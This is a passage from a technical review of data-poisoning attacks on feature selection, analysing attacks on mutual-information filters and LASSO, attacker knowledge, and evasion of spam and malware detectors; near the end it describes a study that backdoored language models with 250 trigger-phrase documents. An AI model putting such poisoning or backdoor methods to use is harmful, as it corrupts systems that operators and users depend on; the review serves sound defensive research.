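| spect (heart scans) | 201 | 17 | 7.8% | 0.224 → 0.233 | 0.223 → 0.239 |
| sonar (sonar echoes) | 156 | 27 | 14.8% | 0.181 → 0.178 | 0.176 → 0.197 |
| landsat (satellite images) | 4,827 | 800 | 14.2% | 0.115 → 0.114 | 0.104 → 0.105 |

The nearest-neighbour classifier's error rose in 98 of the 112 combinations of rule and data set, and the decision tree's rose in 109. For each rule and classifier, the increase was significant at the 1% level in a signed-rank test across the 16 data sets. The largest increase was on wine, where the tree's error rose from 0.083 to 0.277 after selection by a rule called DISR. The attack failed most clearly on semeion, a set of handwritten digits, where the nearest-neighbour error after mRMR fell from 0.226 to 0.204 even though the attacker added 768 rows, a poisoning fraction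 of 39%.

Wine probably suffered so much partly because it has only 13 features. A quota of 15% leaves room for about two, so the feature falsely ranked best takes one place and influences which feature gets the other. Two of the seven rules also coincide here. When only one feature has been selected, mRMR divides by one and becomes MIFS with a multiplier of 1, and the two produced identical results on wine and on heart, another dataset with 13 features. A small quota can't explain all the damage, though, because splice has 60 features and its tree error more than tripled.

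The results also bear on whether a very different selection makes worse predictions, which the LASSO experiment left open. On sonar, semeion and three other sets, the stability index fell to about 0.2 for the most disruptive false best. Yet on sonar the nearest-neighbour error stayed the same or fell slightly for four of the seven rules. The filter had apparently found other features that carried much the same information. Liu and Ditzler note that filters don't take classification into account, so damage to the selection and damage to the classifier need not match.

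When error did increase, it is harder to say how much of the increase came from the feature selection. Liu and Ditzler poisoned the training portion of each data set, but they don't specify whether the classifiers also learned from the added rows. If so, the classifiers would have been less accurate even with the right features, because most columns of an added row come from a real row that may have had a different label. They also don't compare the attack with adding the same number of random rows, which would have been useful for data sets where nearly half the training rows were poison.

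### Why the attack needs so many rows

Across the 112 combinations of data set and rule, the poisoning fraction ranged from 6.9% to 46%. It fell below 10% only on spect and landsat, where neither classifier's error rose by more than 3.7 percentage points. Xiao and colleagues made LASSO's selection almost random with a poisoning fraction below 5%. An attacker who can upload a few files to a malware site could supply a third of the training data only if the operator collects very little.

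Liu and Ditzler attribute the large numbers partly to the attack having to change the distribution of the data instead of pushing points across a decision boundary. In the example with A and B, the attacker had to outweigh the evidence from 20 genuine files, and would have had to outweigh more in a larger dataset. In their tests, the attacker also needed more poisoned data when the promoted feature's own score was lower, so promoting a useless feature took the most.

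Their other reason is the restriction to permitted combinations, which they included because an operator may know from experience that certain combinations never occur and would notice rows that contain them. To test its effect, they dropped the restriction for four data sets and searched for the best rows one at a time. This took fewer rows, and they concluded that the restriction was partly responsible for the high numbers. But they had also changed the search method. The original problem is not guaranteed to be convex, so the interior-point method may miss the best solution, and a better search might have needed fewer rows even with the restriction in place.

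The reported numbers of rows are therefore closer to upper limits on what a capable attacker needs than to exact requirements. Liu and Ditzler also chose the false best that disrupted the selection most, regardless of how many rows it took, and another choice might have done nearly as much harm with fewer. They suggest measuring a spam filter's robustness by the number of rows their algorithm requires, but an operator who did that could easily overestimate how safe her filter is.

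Liu and Ditzler targeted the top feature because later choices depend on it, but it is usually the hardest to displace. An attacker who only wants a particular keyword to enter or leave the selection could use far fewer poisoned rows by working near the cut-off, where scores are close together. The four rows that would have been enough to reverse the order of keywords with 62 and 60 correct files are a poisoning fraction of 3.8%.

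This attack controls only two columns and the label, but the rows can affect more features. Liu and Ditzler think the attack could be extended to more columns, but the space their one-at-a-time greedy search has to cover would then grow exponentially. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes is cruder and doesn't need such a search. At a poisoning fraction of 1%, it raised the scores of tens of thousands of words at once, because every attack email could contain all of them.

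Liu and Ditzler describe their added rows as indistinguishable from real ones, but they argue this from how they built the rows and did not run a detector. Each added row copies a real one except in two columns and the label, so in a data set with hundreds of features, an operator who searched for near-duplicates with conflicting labels might find many of the added rows.

### Attacks designed for other selection methods

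An attacker may not know that the operator uses a filter and may design her poison for LASSO instead. An attack is transferable if it also works on a system it wasn't designed for. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) examines this for classifiers and identifies three main factors: how vulnerable the target is, how complex the attacker's substitute model is, and how closely the two models align. Liu and Ditzler's attack works on seven rules for the simpler reason that they all choose the first feature in the same way. An attack designed for a method that doesn't use mutual information is a harder test of transferability.

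In *Attack Transferability Against Information-Theoretic Feature Selection*, Gupta, Golota and Ditzler (2021) applied gradient-based poisoning, which Xiao and colleagues had used on LASSO, to data from which MIM, MIFS and mRMR then selected features. On five public data sets, the poison could significantly reduce the stability of the selections, though this does not necessarily mean that classifiers made more mistakes. UAMLDA's *Dataset Poisoning*, a code package installable from an account called rpgolota, contains two gradient attacks on feature selection. The package's example uses one of them against an elastic net and poisons 10% of a data set. Gupta and colleagues may have used these attacks, but the package has no explicit link to their study.

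Attacks on LASSO should partly transfer to these filters, because both respond to an association between a feature and the label. In the earlier LASSO example with 300 clean points, the attacker got a feature selected by injecting nine points that had the feature and a positive label. If the feature occurs in 56 of 150 malicious files and 44 of 150 harmless ones, the same nine points roughly double its mutual information with the label, from about 0.005 to 0.011 bits. However, a filter selects the feature only if it now outranks enough others, whereas LASSO selects it once it passes a fixed threshold. Some of the attacker's fine-tuning also has no effect on a filter, because moving a value within the same bin doesn't change the feature's mutual information.

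### Whether filters are safer without a classifier

A filter doesn't use a classifier, so an attacker cannot follow the gradient of a loss function to find the best place for a poisoned point. With fixed bins, no single row can have an outsized influence either. The poisoning fractions in Liu and Ditzler's tests suggest that an attacker must add a lot of data to displace a strong feature. They don't show that filters are harder to poison than LASSO, because Xiao and colleagues tested LASSO on different data and with a different goal. They looked for the points that raised LASSO's loss and penalty most, while Liu and Ditzler stopped as soon as one feature had overtaken another. In *On the Impact of Feature Reduction Techniques on Adversarial Attacks*, Meymani and Razavi-Far (2026) report that a mutual-information filter was one of the two methods that improved robustness most consistently,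 but their poisoning attacks flipped labels or planted a backdoor and did not target the filter.

Because a filter ranks features independently of the classifier, an attacker can corrupt the selection without knowing which classifier the operator will train, and the damage reaches every classifier that uses the selected features. A filter also never checks whether the features it selects lead to good predictions, so the operator gets no warning when a useless feature replaces a useful one. A wrapper does compare error rates, although an attacker who had poisoned the held-out data could distort those too.

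## How much the attacker must know about the training data

Liu and Ditzler's attacker computed her counts from the clean training data. In the PDF malware study, the attacker did about as well with similar files as with the real training files. Deng and colleagues proved that an attacker with one particular goal, getting LASSO to select an irrelevant feature, can be almost certain to succeed if she sees the actual training data and almost certain to fail if she doesn't.

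### Two games

Deng and colleagues describe each attack as a game, a format borrowed from cryptography. The operator draws *n* rows of training data from some distribution, the attacker adds *k* rows, and the operator runs LASSO on all *n* + *k* rows. The attacker wins if her rows cause LASSO to select an irrelevant feature. In the data-aware game, she sees the *n* clean rows before choosing her own. In the data-oblivious game, she knows the distribution and the algorithm but not the clean rows.

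*Obliviousness Makes Poisoning Adversaries Weaker* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the paper, suggests who might attack in this way. A drug company might want an irrelevant factor to look like a cause of a disease so that it can advertise a medicine. If several hospitals pool their patient records on a trusted server, a dishonest participant knows only the records it submits.

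Both versions use the idea of a *k*-unstable feature, which LASSO leaves out when trained on the clean data but can select if *k* permitted rows are added. Each injected row containing only one feature can add 1 to that feature's product with the residuals, so any unselected feature whose product is less than *k* below the threshold λ is *k*-unstable.

### Unstable by chance

Suppose the training data has 300 clean rows and 100,000 irrelevant features, and λ is 25. An irrelevant feature's product with the residuals is rarely zero, because some of its values match the residuals by chance. Suppose these products are independent and follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 5. Without any attack, LASSO then selects at least one irrelevant feature in about 6% of data sets. But in almost every data set a few features come close, and on average about six have a product above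 20 or below −20.

An attacker who sees the data can pick one of these six features and get it selected with five points. Without seeing the data, she must guess both a feature and the sign of its product, and her chance of success with five points is about 1 in 32,000.

| Injected points | Success if she sees the data | Success if she guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 64% | 0.0005% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 0.003% |
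| 10 | almost 100% | 0.13% |
| 20 | almost 100% | 16% |
| 25 | almost 100% | 50% |

Garg and colleagues prove that inserting 2λ points, or 50 here, is enough to add any chosen feature, whatever the training data. Seeing the data therefore matters only to an attacker who can insert fewer points.

### The theorem

In the earlier version, Garg and colleagues planted the unstable feature by adding λ − *k* rows to normally distributed data, each with the label 1 and a value of 1 for the same irrelevant feature. They then shuffled the columns. LASSO gives every irrelevant feature a weight of zero, so an attacker who sees the clean model but not the data can't tell which feature is unstable. If she has only enough points for one attempt and there are *d* irrelevant features, she picks the right one with probability 1/d, which is 1% for 100 features and 0.005% for 20,000. They prove that no strategy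 gives her more than a 4/d chance of success.

Deng and colleagues dispensed with the planted feature and let chance produce one. Their theorem says that for any budget *k* and any two probabilities ε₁ < ε₂ between 0 and 1, there is a feature selection problem in which

P(data-oblivious attacker wins) ≤ ε₁ and P(data-aware attacker wins) ≥ ε₂

For example, ε₁ could be 1% and ε₂ 99%. The first inequality holds for every possible data-oblivious attacker, however clever. The proof goes roughly as follows:

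1. A data-oblivious attacker chooses her rows without seeing the irrelevant columns, so one can treat her rows as fixed and the columns as random.
2. Each irrelevant feature's product then follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and a standard deviation of at most σ√(n + k), where σ is the standard deviation of the feature's values.
3. Her *k* rows can add at most 2*k* to all the products together. The factor is 2 because the residual of an injected point can be as large as 2.
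4. Her best strategy is to spend all of this on one feature. Setting λ = 2k + σ√(2(n + k) ln(2/ε₁)) puts the threshold so high that this works with probability at most ε₁.
5. Each irrelevant feature has some small probability *p* of being *k*-unstable. With *m* such features, the probability that at least one is unstable is 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ. A data-aware attacker can find it, so it is enough to make *m* so large that this probability reaches ε₂.

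One step in the printed proof bounds the probability that at least one irrelevant feature passes the threshold, using a number that doesn't depend on the number of features. This bound is wrong as stated, because with enough features one will pass even without poison. The argument does work for the additional probability due to the poison, which is what the comparison between the attackers requires.

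### The limit on each row

The fourth step depends on Deng and colleagues' requirement that the absolute values of each injected row's features add up to at most 1. An attacker can put the whole amount on one feature or spread it over many, but spreading it is a bad strategy. In the example with λ = 25, putting 20 points on one feature succeeds 16% of the time. With ten points on each of two features, the chance that either is selected falls to 0.27%, because the normal distribution has few values far from its mean.

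If the limit applied to each value separately, the attacker could put a 1 in all 100,000 irrelevant columns of a row. Five such rows, with the label 1 and zeros for the relevant features, would raise every irrelevant feature's product by 5. On average about three features start with a product above 20, so at least one would enter in about 96% of data sets, and the attacker would not need to know which one. Garg and colleagues left open whether any separation between the two kinds of attacker remains under this looser limit.

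Many real systems have the looser limit or none, so the theorem does not cover them. In the SpamBayes attack, a single email could contain the entire dictionary. In the PDF experiment, Xiao and colleagues capped the count of each keyword but not the total, so one injected point could have the maximum value for all 114 keywords.

### Experiments with partial knowledge

Deng and colleagues tested how the attack's effectiveness depends on the share of clean rows the attacker sees. They used artificial data with 300 rows and 500,000 normally distributed features, sets of gene-activity measurements, and MNIST handwritten digits. The attackers injected the one-feature rows described above and saw anywhere from none to all of the clean rows. The attack became gradually more effective as that share increased.

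The results appear as graphs that don't state the numbers of points, but the theorems imply that an attacker needs at most λ points if she sees the training data and at most 2λ if she doesn't.

| Gene data set | Rows | Features | λ | Most points needed, data seen | Most points needed, data not seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMK | 187 | 19,993 | 9.35 | 10 (5.1% of training data) | 19 (9.2%) |
| TOX | 171 | 5,748 | 17 | 17 (9.0%) | 34 (16.6%) |

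For MNIST, λ was 1,000, so the limits are 1,000 and 2,000 points. These limits hold for any feature the attacker chooses. An attacker who sees the data and doesn't mind which feature is selected can pick one close to the threshold and may need only a few points. But on SMK, even an attacker who knows nothing about the rows can plant a feature of her choice with a poisoning fraction of at most 9.2%.

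The example with 100,000 features shows why the number of points an attacker needs falls gradually as she sees more of the rows. If she sees half the rows, she can calculate each feature's product on that half, and the largest is typically about 16. The other half adds nothing to that product on average, so she needs about nine more points for an even chance of reaching 25. By the same calculation, she needs about three points if she sees all the rows, 18 if she sees a tenth of them, and 25 if she sees none.

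### Why similar files were enough for PDF malware

The attacker with limited knowledge in the PDF study by Xiao and colleagues was in much the same position as a data-oblivious attacker. Her different goal is the most likely reason she still did so well. She wanted to raise the overall loss, and the directions in which a classifier is easy to push depend mostly on general differences between malicious and harmless files, which also appear in another sample from the same source.

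A second theorem by Deng and colleagues compares data-aware and data-oblivious attacks on a classifier. The data has two normally distributed features, and the true boundary between the classes is a line through the origin at a random angle. The learner picks the line that makes the fewest errors on the training data. If the attacker injects points equal to a fraction ε of a large clean set, a data-aware attack can raise the error to about ε/2 or more, while a data-oblivious attack raises it by no more than about 2ε² on average. For ε = 10%, these bounds are about 5% and 2%. In a test with 1,000 clean points and 20 runs, the data-aware attack raised the error in proportion to the number of injected points. Three data-oblivious strategies, which used random points and random labels, had no consistent effect.

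But the data-oblivious attacker in this theorem doesn't know the angle of the true boundary. The data-aware attacker in the experiment used that angle to place her points and needed no details of individual training rows. An attacker with surrogate data could have estimated the angle and carried out nearly the same attack. The experiment therefore shows the value of knowing the distribution, which the limited-knowledge attacker in the PDF study also knew.

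In the LASSO example, surrogate data would not help an attacker find an unstable feature in the same way. Another 300 rows from the same source would also contain about six features near the threshold, but they would be different ones, because each got there by chance. Chance probably matters less for PDF keywords, because many of them are associated with malicious or harmless files. A keyword near the threshold in one sample is therefore fairly likely to be near it in another, though neither study measured this.

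The number of features probably matters less than one might expect. With only 114 irrelevant features, a λ of about 17 would give the same 6% rate of accidental selection. For an even chance, an attacker who saw the data would then need about four points, while one who guessed would need 17. With 100,000 features, they needed three and 25 points, respectively. The gap grows slowly because the largest of many normally distributed values grows slowly with their number. The looser limit on rows matters more because it lets an attacker push many PDF keywords at once.

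Other studies suggest that surrogate data is usually good enough for attacks on predictions. The survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022) traces the idea to early work by Nelson and Biggio and their colleagues. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) introduced an attack on linear regression that needs only limited knowledge of the training process. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) describes attacks on image classifiers that still worked when the attacker's training images did not overlap with the victim's, though less well against smaller networks. Deng and colleagues classify bilevel attacks as data-aware because the optimisation relies heavily on the training set, but the PDF result shows that a similar set can replace it.

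A direct comparison of the two findings would require an experiment that gives the PDF attacker the other goal. She would use surrogate files to choose an irrelevant keyword and try to get LASSO to select it. The experiment would compare how many poisoning points she needed with how many an attacker who had the real files needed.

### Secrecy as a defence

Deng and colleagues see their result as a new reason to keep training data private. Companies usually protect data for the sake of the people it describes, and may neglect this if they gain nothing from it. If secrecy also makes their models harder to poison, they benefit too. Unlike secrecy, which stops helping as soon as the data leaks, differential privacy offers some protection against poisoning even if the attacker has read the whole training set. It is a way of training that limits how much any single example can affect the model.

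Keeping the training data secret should help most when there are many irrelevant features, the attacker can add only a few rows, and each row can push only a few features. It does little against an attacker who only wants the detector to make more mistakes and can collect similar data. It also fails against one whose budget is large enough to plant a feature by guessing.

An attacker can often get the training data. Anyone can download the gene data that Deng and colleagues used. A malware detector may learn from files on VirusTotal, some of which an attacker can also obtain. The lists of sources for large collections of web data are public. *SAGE* (2026) cites a finding that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the image collections LAION-400M or COYO-700M by buying expired domains that they listed. When hospitals or other organisations train a model together, each participant knows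 its own share of the data and, in some systems, sees how the model changes in each round.

An operator whose data is public could still keep secret which rows she trains on. In the LASSO example, suppose the operator publishes 600 rows and trains on a random 300. An attacker who looks for the largest product over all 600 rows will typically find a product of about 32, but only about half of it comes from the rows the operator uses. The attacker needs about nine injected points to end up in the training half, so she has to inject about 18. If she had known which 300 rows were used, three points would have been enough.

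Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, proved for many kinds of corruption that any learning algorithm that succeeds on *n* examples against an attacker who hasn't seen the sample can succeed about as well against one who has. The stronger attacker sees the whole of a larger sample and corrupts the same fraction of it, and the algorithm then runs on *n* random examples from that corrupted sample. Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2021), in *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries*, had already shown this for attackers who only add points. Blanc and Valiant conclude that private data gives little more robustness than public data.

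This is consistent with the separation theorem, which compares attackers against LASSO trained on all the available rows, whereas Blanc and Valiant let the operator collect more data and throw most of it away. Their proof uses a sample that grows with n⁴, which is 8.1 billion for 300 training rows. This is an upper bound, so much smaller samples may be enough, but certain tasks do need more data. In *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing*, Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) show this for deciding whether the mean of normally distributed data is zero. The task takes more data if the attacker has seen the clean sample, so they call secrecy "a potential (partial) defense". But the advantage seems to disappear for algorithms that run in reasonable time, and they describe no such gap for estimating a mean or, apparently, for linear regression.

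The equivalence also depends on how many different values an example can take. *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* (Lechner, Bie and Kamath, 2025) constructs a task where examples can take infinitely many values. The task is learnable when the attacker adds points without seeing the sample, but no amount of data makes it learnable when the attacker sees the sample first. The paper calls the task somewhat contrived. PDF keyword counts capped at 20 have a finite number of combinations, so this exception doesn't apply to them.

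Researchers who want guarantees against poisoning generally allow for an attacker who knows the training data. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026), for example, assumes an attacker who knows all the training data, the settings of the learning algorithm and the model's parameters at every step of training. A guarantee proved under that assumption still holds if the data leaks.

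## Whether using fewer features reduces the damage

Attackers can corrupt feature selection, but an operator may still want to use it if the finished detector makes fewer mistakes under attack with selection than without it. Meymani and Razavi-Far made this comparison for several classifiers and reduction methods. In most of their tests, poisoning did less damage with fewer features, but the difference was often small, and their measure of damage can make selection look better than it is.

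### A comparison on malware

They used a malware data set called APT, short for "advanced persistent threat", a term for well-organised hacking groups. It has more than 11,000 samples in 16 classes and more than 260 features. They trained five kinds of classifier on 80% of the samples and tested them on the rest, with all the features and after each of four reduction methods:

- A mutual-information filter scores each feature separately, as MIM does.
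- Permutation importance shuffles the values of one feature and measures how much worse a trained model becomes.
- Recursive feature elimination trains a model, drops the least important feature, and repeats.
- PCA combines features into new ones instead of selecting any.

They poisoned the training data in two ways. In one attack, they changed the labels of 5% or 15% of the samples, chosen at random from those near the boundary of a support vector machine. In the other, they planted a backdoor by adding 0.01 to every second feature in 20% of the samples and giving those samples the attacker's label. They then added 0.01 to the same features in all the test samples. The attacker knew the training data, the test data and the model, and she altered existing samples instead of injecting new ones. For the backdoor, she had to control about 1,800 training samples.

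Meymani and Razavi-Far introduced a mitigation score to compare the damage:

(clean accuracy − accuracy under attack, with all features) − (clean accuracy − accuracy under attack, with reduced features)

The score is positive if the attack costs the classifier less accuracy after the reduction. Under the two poisoning attacks, the scores were as follows:

| Classifier | Mitigation score for accuracy |
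|---|---|
| Support vector machine | Positive for all four methods, but small for recursive elimination and PCA |
| Neural network | Moderately positive for all four |
| Decision tree | Close to zero, mostly positive |
| Nearest neighbours | Close to zero for all four |
| Random forest | Positive for permutation importance, about zero for PCA, negative for mutual information, mostly negative for recursive elimination |

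A random forest combines many decision trees and considers only a random subset of the features at each split, which may be why removing features beforehand helped it little. The scores close to zero could be due to chance, because each score combines four accuracies, and an accuracy of 90% on about 2,200 test samples has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points.

All four methods shrink the data, but permutation importance and mutual information gave the most consistent improvements. The number of features therefore can't be the whole explanation. Meymani and Razavi-Far don't report how many features each method kept, so readers can't compare the methods at the same number of features.

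### What the mitigation score leaves out

Suppose an attack reduces a detector's accuracy from 0.90 to 0.80 with all the features, and from 0.85 to 0.80 with feature selection. The mitigation score is 0.10 − 0.05 = +0.05, even though selection doesn't change accuracy under attack and lowers it when there is no attack. If accuracy with selection fell from 0.85 to 0.78 instead, the score would still be +0.03, although selection would have made the detector less accurate both with and without the attack.

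Rearranged, the formula gives the accuracy that selection adds under attack minus the accuracy it adds on clean data. A method can therefore get a positive score just by lowering accuracy on clean data. A method that improves the detector can also get a negative score. If selection raised clean accuracy from 0.90 to 0.93 and accuracy under attack from 0.80 to 0.82, the score would be −0.01, though any operator would prefer the detector with selection.

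Meymani and Razavi-Far acknowledge that the score measures relative robustness, not absolute performance. But they report their results as mitigation scores, without the underlying accuracies. The positive scores therefore don't show that any classifier was more accurate under attack with fewer features.

Their poisoning was also an easy test for the selection methods, because none of it was designed against them. A sample near the boundary resembles more than one class, so changing its label probably has little effect on which features separate the classes. Liu and Ditzler's attacker, by contrast, built every row to support a false feature and weaken the true best one. The backdoor was a poor test of selection too, because its pattern covered half of all the features. Any 30 features chosen without regard to the pattern would still include about 15 that carried it. Selection has a better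 chance of removing a backdoor that relies on a few rare features.

### Why irrelevant features help the attacker

A more general reason to expect selection to help is that irrelevant features give the attacker more ways to poison the data. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, attacked support vector machines whose operator removed outliers before training and even knew the true average of each class. On handwritten digits and on photos of dogs and fish, the error never exceeded 4%, even when the attacker added 30 poisoned images for every 100 clean ones. On IMDB, a set of 25,000 reviews to be classified as positive or negative, adding 750 poisoned reviews (2.9% of the resulting total) raised the error from 12% to 23%.

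Steinhardt and colleagues attribute the difference to IMDB's high dimension and its many irrelevant features. Each of its 89,527 distinct words is a feature, and most have little to do with whether a review is positive. These words make ordinary reviews differ widely from one another without moving the two classes any further apart, so an operator who wants to keep the ordinary reviews has to accept very unusual ones as well.

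A simple example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the features are independent, each has a standard deviation of 1, and the centres of the two classes are 4 apart. With *d* features, a typical example is about √d from the centre of its class. With 25 features that distance is 5, so an outlier filter can reject anything much further away. Adding 2,475 irrelevant features raises the typical distance to 50, so the filter has to accept points more than 12 times as far from their class centre as the two centres are from each other.

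However, the number of features alone is a poor predictor of the damage. The photos of dogs and fish had 2,048 features for 1,800 training images, and the Enron spam data had 5,166 features for 4,137 emails. The emails were much easier to attack, even though these ratios are almost the same. The photo features came from a neural network already trained to recognise objects, so a larger share of them was probably relevant.

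Suya and colleagues define the reach of the poison as the range of permitted outputs divided by the distance between the classes. For a linear classifier whose features all lie between 0 and 1, the range is the sum of the absolute weights. An irrelevant feature that gets some weight by chance increases the reach because it adds to this sum but contributes nothing to the distance between the classes on new data.

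Suppose a detector gives a weight of 1 to each of ten useful features, and the classes' average values differ by 0.4 on each feature. The range is 10, the distance is 4, and the reach is 2.5. If the detector also gives weights of about 0.05, some positive and some negative, to 1,000 irrelevant features, the range grows to 60 and the reach to 15. Removing the irrelevant features would bring the reach back to 2.5.

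Suya and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the damage in terms of this range. A support vector machine minimises the hinge loss, which is zero for a point on the correct side of the boundary with some margin to spare, and otherwise grows in proportion to how far the point is from meeting that condition. The argument has three steps:

1. The error rate on clean data is at most the average hinge loss on it.
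2. The poisoned model minimises the clean loss plus ε times the loss on the poison, where ε is the ratio of poisoned to clean points. This total can't be higher than it would be for the clean model.
3. Under the clean model, no permitted point can have a loss above 1 plus the range.

The error after poisoning is therefore at most the clean model's loss plus ε(1 + range). In the example with ε = 3%, the second term is 0.33 with ten features and 1.83 with 1,010. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the theorem doesn't rule out any error rate for the larger model, though an attacker may not be able to cause a high one.

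LASSO's penalty is the same sum of absolute weights, so LASSO limits the range directly. But it has to identify the irrelevant features from the poisoned data. An attacker who gets irrelevant features selected regains some of her influence, and if useful features drop out in exchange, the distance between the classes also shrinks. Removing the irrelevant words from IMDB and repeating the attack would test the explanation most directly, but Steinhardt and colleagues did not do this.

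Suya and colleagues tested the effect of better features by training linear classifiers to distinguish trucks from ships, using features from several neural networks of different quality. Features from better networks separated the two classes more clearly, reduced the reach of the poison, and lowered the damage. The correlation between the increase in error and each of two measures of separation was −0.98. The results were similar when the networks had not been trained on trucks or ships.

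In these tests the attacker could not poison the networks that produced the features. An operator could try to get a similar benefit by selecting features on older data that she trusts and using new, untrusted data only to update the features' weights. An attacker could then still distort the weights but not the selection. However, any new keyword that malware authors start to use would have no effect on the detector's output until the operator has trusted examples of it.

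### Counting the labels an attacker must change

More recent work tries to measure how vulnerable a particular data set is, so that an operator doesn't have to rely on testing a handful of known attacks. Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, consider an attacker who wants a particular input, such as her own loan application, to get the label she chooses. She can change training labels but not features, and she knows only that the classifier is linear. They define robustness as the smallest number of label changes after which some linear classifier fits every training label and gives her input the label she wants. In one of their examples, changing two labels was enough to get a handwritten 0 classified as a 4.

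They prove that finding this number is NP-complete, so their program, RobustRange, calculates a lower and an upper limit instead. For the lower limit, it splits the training data into small parts, solves the problem exactly for each part, and adds up the results. For the upper limit, it adds enough copies of the chosen input, with the desired label, to outnumber the real examples. It then trains a classifier on all the data and counts the original examples the classifier gets wrong.

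Across 15 data sets, the average upper limit ranged from about 1% to 32% of the training labels. The lower and upper limits can be far apart, averaging 87 and 2,542 labels for a census data set with 80,136 training examples.

By this definition, removing features can never make a data set less robust. A classifier with the full set can match any classifier that uses the reduced set by giving the other features a weight of zero, so extra features can't make the changed labels harder to fit. The results for text are consistent with this. Gupta and colleagues represented five text collections both by 300 word features and by 768 features from the language model BERT. The upper limit was lower with the BERT features for four of the five collections. For one set of reviews, it fell from 25% of the labels to 16%. But the two representations differ in kind as well as in length, so the number of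 features may not be the reason.

Like the mitigation score, this measure can make a bad classifier look good. It counts every training label that the linear classifier doesn't fit, including those it would have got wrong without an attack. If no linear classifier can fit more than 70% of the labels, the robustness is at least 30% before any attack. An operator could raise the measured robustness by removing useful features.

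It can also overstate what a real attacker needs, since an attacker doesn't have to make all the labels fit. On the same reviews with word features, an older program called IP-RELABEL, which uses the victim's model and loss function, generated about 67 label changes on average, while RobustRange's upper limit was 1,758. The smaller attack produced the desired result 61% of the time and the larger one 99%, but an attacker might accept the lower success rate in order to change far fewer labels.

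### Fewer features and evasion

Feature selection that makes poisoning harder can still make the detector easier to evade. For example, suppose two linear spam filters have the same total weight, but one uses three words with a weight of 1 each and the other uses 30 words with a weight of 0.1 each. Both have a constant of −1.5, so a message that contains all of a filter's words gets an output of 1.5 and counts as spam. The spammer has to remove two words to get past the first filter and 15 to get past the second.

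*Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (Zhang, Chan and colleagues, 2020) describes two ways to measure this. Hardness of evasion is the average number of changes a malicious example needs to pass as harmless, if the attacker makes the best possible changes. Weight evenness depends only on how the classifier distributes its weight, and ranges from 0, if a single feature has all of it, to 1, if all features have equal absolute weight. A PDF detector that gives equal weight to 20 of 114 keywords and none to the rest has an evenness of 0.17.

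In *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* (2014), Li and Vorobeychik tested how feature selection affects spam filters trained on Enron emails. They ranked words by the difference between their frequencies in spam and in legitimate mail, and kept between 5 and 1,000 of them. They then simulated a spammer who could send a limited number of test messages and make limited changes to her text. For all four types of classifier they tried, the number of features that minimized error tended to be higher with the spammer than without her. An operator who chooses the number of features by testing without such a spammer will therefore tend to keep too few.

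The problem is worse if the spammer can replace one feature with another that works equally well. If a filter has selected "money" but not "cash", she can write "cash" instead without changing the meaning, or she can misspell "clearance" as "claerance". Rules such as mRMR may make this easier, because they avoid selecting features that carry much the same information.

One remedy Li and Vorobeychik tested treats a group of interchangeable words as a single feature, which reduces the number of features without leaving synonyms for the spammer to use. On the Enron emails, it often did better than two existing methods designed for adversarial settings, but it did relatively poorly on another spam collection. Their second method combines LASSO's penalty with a model of how spammers respond to the filter. It did better than the alternatives on all three data sets and kept more features when the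 spammer could send more test messages.

Zhang and colleagues use a wrapper that simulates the attacker. At each step, the wrapper chooses the features that maximise estimated accuracy plus a constant times the difficulty of evasion. According to Meymani and Razavi-Far, this made spam and PDF malware detectors harder to evade than ordinary wrappers did. The method needs a lot of computation because it simulates attacks for every subset it considers. It also assumes clean training data, so an attacker who could poison the data might distort the estimates of both accuracy and difficulty of evasion.

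Using fewer features makes some kinds of evasion easier, but not others. If an attacker can change each feature by at most δ, she can move the output of a linear classifier by at most δ times the sum of the absolute weights. If she can change only *k* features, but each by its full range of 0 to 1, she can move the output by at most the sum of the *k* largest absolute weights. LASSO's penalty directly reduces the first sum, but may do little to reduce the second if it concentrates the weight on a few features.

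This would suggest that LASSO's penalty helps mainly against attackers who change many features slightly. But *On Sparse Feature Attacks in Adversarial Learning* (Wang et al., 2014) recommends it against attackers who change only a few features, so that their spam still looks like spam to the reader. The recommendation may depend on how the paper models the attacker's costs. A strong penalty also shrinks all the weights, including the largest, so it can offer some protection even if it leaves them uneven.

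Meymani and Razavi-Far's test-time attack made many small changes. They searched for the single number, up to 0.25 or 0.5 in size, that did the most harm when added to every feature value in the test set. With all four reduction methods, the support vector machine and the neural network lost less accuracy, which agrees with the calculation for small changes. Results for the other classifiers were mixed, and PCA made nearest neighbours considerably more vulnerable. These results don't contradict Li and Vorobeychik, because their spammer changed only selected words. Like that spammer, a malware author is more likely to alter a few convenient features than to shift all 260 by the same amount.

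An attacker could also combine poisoning with evasion, by poisoning the data so that the selector picks features she can easily change later. Xiao and colleagues didn't test this integrity attack, but a small selected set would make it more rewarding. If a detector uses ten features and she caused three of them to be selected, she may need to change little else in her malware to evade detection.

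### Models that learn their own features

A neural network forms its own features during training, so the operator has no separate list of them to shorten or protect. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They planted a backdoor with documents in which random text followed a trigger phrase, so that the trained model would produce gibberish after the phrase. The attack failed with 100 such documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, even though the largest model learned from over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. In the earlier example of a mutual-information filter, an attacker facing 100 times as much clean data needed about 100 times as many poisoned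 rows, because she had to outweigh a real association. A trigger phrase that hardly ever occurs in clean text has no such association to outweigh, which may be why more clean data gave so little protection. Further training on clean text gradually weakened a similar backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the additional training used to make a language model a safe assistant.

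## Removing suspicious points before features are selected

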